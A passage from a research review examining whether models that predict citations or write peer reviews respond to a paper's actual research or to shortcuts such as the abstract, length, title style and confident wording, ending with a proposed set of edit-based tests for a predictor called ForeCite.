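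This part of the work relies on examples and doesn't count how often each pattern occurred. The examples do fit the table, where the abstract, which usually reports results, predicts better than the hypothesis, which can't report them. But the model's input includes only the claim of a speedup, not the measurements behind it, so a false claim would raise its prediction as much as a true one.

### ReviewGuard without the body

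Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, report what looks like a direct answer to the question of how much the body adds. They trained a seven-billion-parameter language model to write peer reviews, then used reinforcement learning to bring its ratings into line with later citations. They tested it on machine learning papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. These are the Spearman correlations with citations, along with one of their simpler baselines:

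| Model and input | Correlation |
|---|---|
| ReviewGuard, title, abstract and body | 0.776 |
| The same, with author names and affiliations removed | 0.768 |
| ReviewGuard, title and abstract only | 0.741 |
| Linear model trained on title and abstract embeddings | 0.49 |

ReviewGuard received little of each paper's body. Rasool and colleagues limited the instructions and the paper together to 2,048 tokens and discarded the rest of the text. That leaves room for roughly 1,000 words after the abstract, which in most papers means the introduction. The experiment therefore compares an abstract with an abstract plus a longer restatement of it, and includes almost none of the methods or results. The drop from 0.776 to 0.741 is thus not good evidence that the body hardly matters.

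It is also a test-time ablation, so 0.741 reflects both the value of the abstract and the effect of a gap the model didn't see in training. A version trained on titles and abstracts might do better. Removing author names was unlikely to have a large effect, because the prompt had no author field and only names within the text could be removed.

The linear model is the true partial-input baseline here, and it scored far lower than ReviewGuard did with the same titles and abstracts. A baseline's score depends on the model as well as the text, so it sets only a lower limit on how much the text can predict.

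The correlations are also high partly because Rasool and colleagues used only the 1,000 most cited of 2,365 eligible papers. On all 2,365, the correlation with the longer input was 0.612. They don't report the effect of removing the body for the full set.

### Surrogate features in the body

A citation predictor that does well without the title and abstract may still not be using the research, because the body also contains surrogate features.

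Konan and colleagues tested how well features that a script can count, such as length, figure references and words per sentence, predict whether ICLR accepted a paper. A simple statistical model given dozens of these features was right 61.1% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Their language model, trained on the text itself, reached 66.0%, and a version trained on images of the pages reached 68.3%. Guessing gets 50%, so the simple model achieved about 70% of the text model's advantage over chance.

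Length had the largest weight. With everything else equal, a paper one standard deviation longer than average had about 1.6 times the odds of acceptance. Longer papers may contain more experiments, which reviewers have good reason to like, but padding would raise this model's prediction just as much. (Some of the features describe the title and abstract, so the figure of 61.1% isn't for the body alone.)

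Simple features predict acceptance, but this doesn't prove that the language model uses them. Konan and colleagues added the counts to the model's input, and accuracy rose by less than one point. They take this as a sign that the model already picks up such signals from the text. It could also mean that the model made little use of the extra numbers. Comparing the language model's predictions with the simple model's, paper by paper, would be more informative, because a language model that relied on length should make many of the same mistakes.

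Appearance may be another surrogate. When Konan and colleagues shrank all the pages of a paper into a single image, the underlying model could recover only about 30% of the text, down from about 80%. Accuracy fell by 2.2 points to 66.1%, which matches the text model. They can't rule out that the remaining legible text accounts for this accuracy, but a paper's layout and figures are evidently quite informative about its chances.

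A carelessly built dataset can contain much cruder surrogates. Konan and colleagues examined one that an earlier project had used to test an automated reviewer. Its accepted papers were final versions and its rejected papers were anonymous submissions, so 74.5% of the accepted papers had an acknowledgements section, compared with 2.8% of the rejected ones. With equal numbers of each, accepting only the papers with that section would be right 86% of the time, well above Konan and colleagues' best result on ICLR papers. A model could learn this rule from the body alone, so removing the abstract wouldn't affect it.

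Biomedical papers could offer ForeCite similar cues, such as the size of a trial or a heading that only certain journals use.

### When is using the abstract a shortcut?

The best defence of a citation predictor that relies on abstracts is that abstracts may be a real cause of citations, since readers often see little else. Zhao and colleagues add that a paper's title and abstract usually convey its contribution and novelty. Rasool and colleagues treat citations as a noisy measure of attention, and a model meant to predict attention should use whatever attracts it.

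I find this convincing for forecasting, with one reservation. An abstract can predict citations in at least three ways:

- It attracts readers, for instance because it is clear or contains the terms people search for.
- It reports a strong result, and the result earns the citations.
- It names a popular topic, on which most papers get cited.

A forecaster can use all three as long as authors keep writing abstracts as they do now. But suppose an author rewrites a modest abstract to sound like a breakthrough. If the first explanation is right, the paper will gain citations and a higher forecast is correct. If the second is right, the higher forecast is too high, because the result is still modest. A model can't learn to tell these explanations apart from past papers, because each was published with only one abstract.

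This matters once authors know that a model is scoring them. Zhao and colleagues warn researchers not to embellish their abstracts to raise the prediction. Rasool and colleagues describe an author who keeps revising the text until the score passes an editor's threshold, though they say they didn't test for this. The same model, with the same weights, could therefore work well for a librarian forecasting demand but be taking a shortcut when a journal uses it to screen submissions.

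The defence fails for a model that is supposed to judge the quality of research. Two drug trials could have identical abstracts even if one assigned patients to treatments at random and the other let doctors choose who got the drug. A model that relies only on the abstract has to give both the same score, however much data it was trained on.

Training on citations makes this worse, because citations are a poor proxy for expert judgment. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* reports a correlation of only 0.19 between review scores and the logarithm of monthly citations across 15,002 accepted papers. Restricting the sample to accepted papers probably lowered that figure, and review scores are noisy, but the two clearly measure different things.

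Titles and abstracts alone partly predict what reviewers think. On a sample of ICLR papers, predictions from titles and abstracts had a correlation of 0.33 with the average review score, while a single human reviewer's score had a correlation of 0.41 with the average of the others. Such predictions may be good enough for deciding which submissions to read first. They are little help with the papers that most need a judge of quality, those whose methods can't fully support the claims in their abstracts.

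## Testing whether a model responds to content

Saliency and ablation can show where information enters a model's prediction, but not what the model computes from it. Suppose a trial reports that 18% of patients relapsed on a new drug and 30% on a placebo. One toy model subtracts the first number from the second and outputs 12, the drug's benefit. Another adds them and outputs 48, a meaningless total. In both models, the gradient for each number has magnitude 1, and setting either number to zero changes both outputs by the same absolute amount. Swapping the numbers distinguishes the models, because the first model's output changes from 12 to −12 while the second's stays at 48.

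One working definition of understanding is that a model's output changes when something that matters changes, and stays the same when only the presentation changes. Both conditions are necessary. A model that predicts the same citation rate for every paper meets the second while ignoring content, and a model that reacts to every word meets the first while also reacting to presentation.

Which features of a text matter depends on the task. A catchier title is irrelevant to judging a paper's research quality, but it could matter for forecasting its citations.

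### Finding ignored words, then changing them

*Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) predates current language models but is still the standard example of using saliency to form a hypothesis and then testing it with edits to the input. One of the three networks in the study answered questions about photographs and got 61.1% right. The researchers computed integrated gradients for the words of each question, with an empty question as the baseline. Words like "what", "how" and "there" often scored high, while many nouns scored close to zero. The network seemed to be reacting to words that carried little content and ignoring what the questions were about.

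To test the first suspicion, they changed the ignored words. The network correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?", and it gave the same answer when they changed "symmetrical" to "spherical". They then replaced the subject in questions that the network had answered correctly with a noun that usually scored low, such as "childhood" or "copyrights". The answer stayed the same 75.6% of the time. A question about the copyrights in a photograph may have no right answer, so an unchanged answer isn't always a mistake. But a network that used the subject should have changed its answer more often.

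To test the second suspicion, they put empty phrases in front of the questions. They built three phrases from high-scoring words and three controls from words with low scores:

| Phrase added | Words used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 61.1% |
| "in not a lot of words" | High-scoring | 35.5% |
| "in not many words" | High-scoring | 32.5% |
| "what is the answer to" | High-scoring | 31.7% |
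| "answer this" | Low-scoring | 55.7% |
| "tell me" | Low-scoring | 51.3% |
| "answer this for me" | Low-scoring | 49.8% |

The attributions correctly predicted which phrases would lower accuracy more. If a question counts as correct only when the network answers it correctly with each of the three harmful phrases, accuracy falls to 19%, compared with 46.9% for the three control phrases.

A second network answered questions about tables by choosing a sequence of operations. Four phrases that added no meaning, each tried before and after the question, together lowered its accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%. Control phrases lowered it only to 27.1%.

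One of its correct answers shows why a sensible heatmap isn't enough. For "which nation earned the most gold medals?", the word "gold" had a high score, as it should. But "gold" triggered an instruction to take the first row, which was right only because the table listed the countries in order of rank. On a version of the test set with tables altered to expose this shortcut, accuracy fell to 23%.

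### Metamorphic testing

Nobody knows how many citations an edited paper would have received, so a model's prediction for it can't be marked right or wrong. Software testers handle such problems with metamorphic testing, which checks whether the outputs for related inputs are related as expected. For example, a classifier should give two texts with the same meaning the same label, whatever the correct label is.

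In *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, Chen and Besenk (2026) studied whether attribution helps find edits that break this rule. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, BART-large and two versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B to classify film reviews, news stories and reports from the software site GitHub. A 20-billion-parameter language model then edited the texts in two ways. In an ablation, it removed the word with the highest attribution or replaced it with a weaker one, such as "good" for "superb". In an injection, it added a misleading word to the text. An automatic filter rejected edits that seemed to change the meaning or read unnaturally.

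The failures appear to come from shortcuts. BART-large misclassified software reports once the word "bug" was removed, even when the rest of the text clearly described an error. A news classifier changed its label for a headline about European stocks when the edit removed "(AFP)", the name of a news agency.

Choosing words by attribution worked slightly better than choosing them at random. With ablation, 4.63% of edits passed the filter and changed the prediction when words were chosen by attribution, compared with 3.91% when they were chosen at random. With injection, the figures were 2.76% and 2.67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chen and Besenk's main result, 2.3 times as many failures, compares edits by a language model with simple rule-based edits, so most of that gain comes from better editing. These comparisons also used occlusion, which masks one word at a time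 and records the change in the output, because it had worked better than integrated gradients. They therefore provide little evidence about how well gradients identify which words to edit.

The filter made a much larger difference. Deleting the top word changed 17.57% of DistilBERT's predictions on film reviews, but only 1.71% of the edits both changed the prediction and passed the filter. Without the filter, the model would have looked about ten times as brittle. Even with it, some edits are doubtful. One published example changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective", and a good classifier might well change its prediction in response. Human raters found 74% of the language model's ablations both fluent and faithful to the original label, but only 41% of its injections.

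### Titles and confident wording

For scientific papers, the simplest presentation test changes the title and leaves the abstract alone. Du (2025), in *TitleTrap*, did this with 100 abstracts written by GPT-4o-mini, half on computer vision and half on language processing. Each had a branded title with a colon ("VisionNet: A Comprehensive Architecture for Visual Recognition"), a plain title and a title in the form of a question. GPT-4o and Claude scored all three titles for clarity, originality and significance, then picked the strongest:

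| Model and input | Branded | Plain | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, title and abstract | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude, title only | 73% | 1% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, title and abstract | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-4o, title only | 66% | 0% | 34% |

Du concludes that title style can change how language models score scientific work. The design doesn't support this, because the prompt showed the titles side by side and asked the models to rate the titles, not the paper. Preferring one title to another is a reasonable response. The branded title also seems to have been option A every time, so part of the preference could be for whichever option comes first. The plain titles had to keep the invented name without a colon, which made some of them awkward, such as "VisionNet as a Comprehensive Architecture for Visual Recognition". A better test would show the model one title at a time, ask it to score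 the paper, and compare the scores.

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) showed reviewer models one version of a paper at a time. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of 504 ICLR submissions in a more confident style and a more cautious one, with instructions to leave the claims and evidence unchanged. Two further versions imitated native and non-native academic English. Across six reviewer models, confident wording had a strong and consistent effect on the reviews. The difference between native and non-native style had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

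The cautious rewrites changed the amount of hedging more than the confident ones did. They had 13.6 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. The result may reflect a penalty for heavy hedging more than a reward for confidence. Hedging also arguably changes the content as well as the presentation, since "the drug may reduce relapse" is a weaker claim than "the drug reduces relapse". The cautious versions scored lowest of the four on an automatic check of factual consistency, at 0.895 out of 1, although their score rose to 0.935 when the researchers removed the hedges and intensifiers.

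Small effects on a model don't always change its final decisions. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026) tested 11 models that check scientific claims against a table or figure. Rewriting the claims in a cautious tone consistently shifted the models' probabilities, even where accuracy stayed the same. ForeCite outputs a continuous number, which would show such shifts directly.

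### Flaws inserted into papers

The other half of the definition requires edits that matter. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, made such edits to 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. Their program first extracted each paper's main findings, the conclusions behind them and the results behind those. It then broke one of the links, in one of three ways:

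- It misstated a finding, for instance by turning a correlation into a cause.
- It added an unsupported result to a conclusion, such as a 7% improvement that no experiment had measured.
- It weakened or negated a result while leaving the conclusion in place. In one table, a consistency score of 0.907 became 0.807.

For comparison, they made neutral edits, such as switching between British and American spelling or moving the tables to the end. They compared reviews of the edited and original papers by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments and the overall score. The reviewers included GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and two models fine-tuned on peer reviews. None of them responded significantly more to the flaws than to the neutral edits on any of the three measures.

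A simulated reviewer that reported every flaw and lowered its score did differ significantly, so the method can detect a full response. It might still miss a reviewer that notices one flaw in ten. The reviews before and after a neutral edit shared only 27% to 57% of their points, depending on the system, and that much variation makes a weak response to flaws hard to detect.

More recent experiments test whether a review mentions the specific error. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, inserted 145 errors into 55 ICLR submissions and tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The models detected 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary prompt and 22.2% when prompted to check the paper's statements against each other. With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as "accuracy degrades with depth" in a paper whose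 tables show the opposite. The models' scores also hardly depended on paper quality. Given only the text, both gave average scores between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 to clearly rejected, borderline and clearly accepted papers, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8.

Stronger models do much better. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81% in machine learning papers. A system that combined several models with code and retrieved references found 71% and 77%. Two smaller open systems, built on models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, found less than 3% in either field. These two are the most similar to ForeCite, whose best version is also a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model. *How Well Does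 AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that current models caught the first set of errors planted in psychology papers so easily that the benchmark needed subtler ones.

A reviewer can mention an error without lowering its score, and a citation predictor produces only a score. Nguyen and Bagci (2026), in *PaperAnchor*, had three sizes of Claude review 60 papers in several versions. When five numbers in the text were wrong, more than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of them, yet the score fell by at most about 3 points out of 100. Quoting a number doesn't always mean noticing that it is wrong, because quotes in a review's summary also counted. A small drop in score may be fair when the wrong numbers look like typing errors next to a correct table. By the working definition, the reviewers failed much more clearly when Nguyen and Bagci removed the entire experiments section and every table,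 because no reviewer's average score fell by as much as 10 points.

All of these experiments depend on the inserted flaws being real. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which describes a trial of AI reviews at the AAAI-26 conference, two people inspected 35 errors that a language model had inserted. They agreed that 22 were flaws a reviewer should report and that 9 were too minor to mention, so a reviewer would have been right to ignore those 9.

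### Features inside the model

A different approach is to examine what a model represents internally. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that expresses each of a language model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Researchers name the features by reading the texts that activate them most.

*How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (McCoubrey, Salatino and colleagues, 2026) applied existing autoencoders to two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. The researchers gave Gemma information about computer science papers, had it write a three-sentence summary of each, and averaged the feature values over the summary. A decision tree, which classifies by a short series of yes-or-no questions, used these averages to separate the most cited quarter of papers from the least cited quarter. Its accuracy was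 65% to 72%, depending on the configuration, compared with 65% for a BERT classifier and 50% for guessing.

In all three configurations, the tree used a feature for surveys and literature reviews, which tend to attract more citations. Other features responded to the names of technologies such as cloud computing, or to academic style. The features that helped the tree predict journal prestige included one for randomised controlled trials.

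Unlike a heatmap, a feature can represent a property of a whole text, such as being a review article, even if no single token does. Researchers could use such features to form more specific hypotheses than "the model uses the abstract". For example, they might hypothesize that ForeCite predicts high citation rates for anything that reads like a review.

McCoubrey and colleagues also infer that language models have an implicit understanding of what makes research good, which goes well beyond their evidence. The decision tree used the features, but nothing in the experiment shows that Gemma would use them to judge a paper. Some labels are also guesses, and the researchers describe five of the 15 features listed for citations as ambiguously defined. More importantly, a feature for randomised trials may detect only the topic, so it could be equally active for a sound trial and for one whose methods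 section reveals that doctors chose who got the drug. Suppressing the feature inside a trained citation predictor would show whether the predictor relies on it, but testing whether the predictor responds to the methods would still require editing them.

### A test for a model like ForeCite

The most useful test would combine edits that matter with edits that shouldn't, and compare two accounts of the model. On the shortcut account, it predicts citations from the title and abstract and largely ignores the rest. On the content account, it uses the research reported in the body. They make different predictions for three edits:

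| Edit | Shortcut account | Content account |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange the titles and abstracts of two matched papers | The prediction follows the abstract | The prediction stays closer to the body's original |
| Reverse a result in the body only | Almost no change | A clear change |
| Rewrite the style only | A change, mainly when the rewrite covers the title or abstract | Almost no change |

Each edit needs a neutral edit of the same length for comparison, as with sham removals. The papers should be newer than the language model's training data, and every edited passage has to fall within the model's input limit.

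**Exchanging abstracts.** The two papers should match in subject, journal, month and length, but have very different predictions. For papers A and B,

share following the abstract = (prediction for A − prediction for A's body with B's abstract) ÷ (prediction for A − prediction for B)

If the model predicts 1.0 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for the mixture, the share is (1.0 − 0.4) ÷ (1.0 − 0.2) = 0.75. A share near 1 favours the shortcut account, and a share near 0 counts strongly against it. A share near one half favours neither, because a model that treats the abstract and body as accurate descriptions of the same research would also produce it. The test has to swap titles along with abstracts, because the old title could otherwise preserve part of the old prediction.

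One test is to reverse a trial's result. If 18% of patients relapsed on the drug and 30% on the placebo, swapping the two numbers makes the drug appear harmful without adding or removing a word, so a model that only counts favourable vocabulary can't detect the change. The tables, discussion and conclusion have to be edited as well as the results section, because any of them could reveal the original result.

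An unchanged prediction would be ambiguous if the model expected helpful and harmful drugs to attract equal numbers of citations. Reversing the result in the abstract as well provides the missing comparison. With invented predictions, the four versions might look like this:

| Result in abstract | Result in body | Shortcut account | Content account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.60 | 0.60 |
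| Original | Reversed | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Reversed | Original | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Under both explanations, the fully reversed paper scores 0.30 lower, so the model responds to the result somewhere in the paper, and the second row shows where. If the first and last rows were equal, the test would give no information about the body, and the researcher would need a different kind of result.

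The same language model should rewrite each paper in a confident style and a cautious style, so that its own writing patterns affect both versions equally. Rewriting the abstract and body separately would show which one affects the tested model's output. The number of hedges should stay within the range found in published papers, and neither version should strengthen or weaken claims such as "may reduce."

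Unlike the chatbots in the review experiments, ForeCite returns a number without writing any text, so random variation in wording can't affect the result. If an edit's effect on the model's output varies between papers with a standard deviation of 0.15, about 200 papers would give an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.03. The average absolute change is also worth reporting.

Two or more specialists should check the edits without seeing the model's predictions. They should judge whether each reversal affects what the paper establishes and whether each stylistic rewrite leaves it intact.
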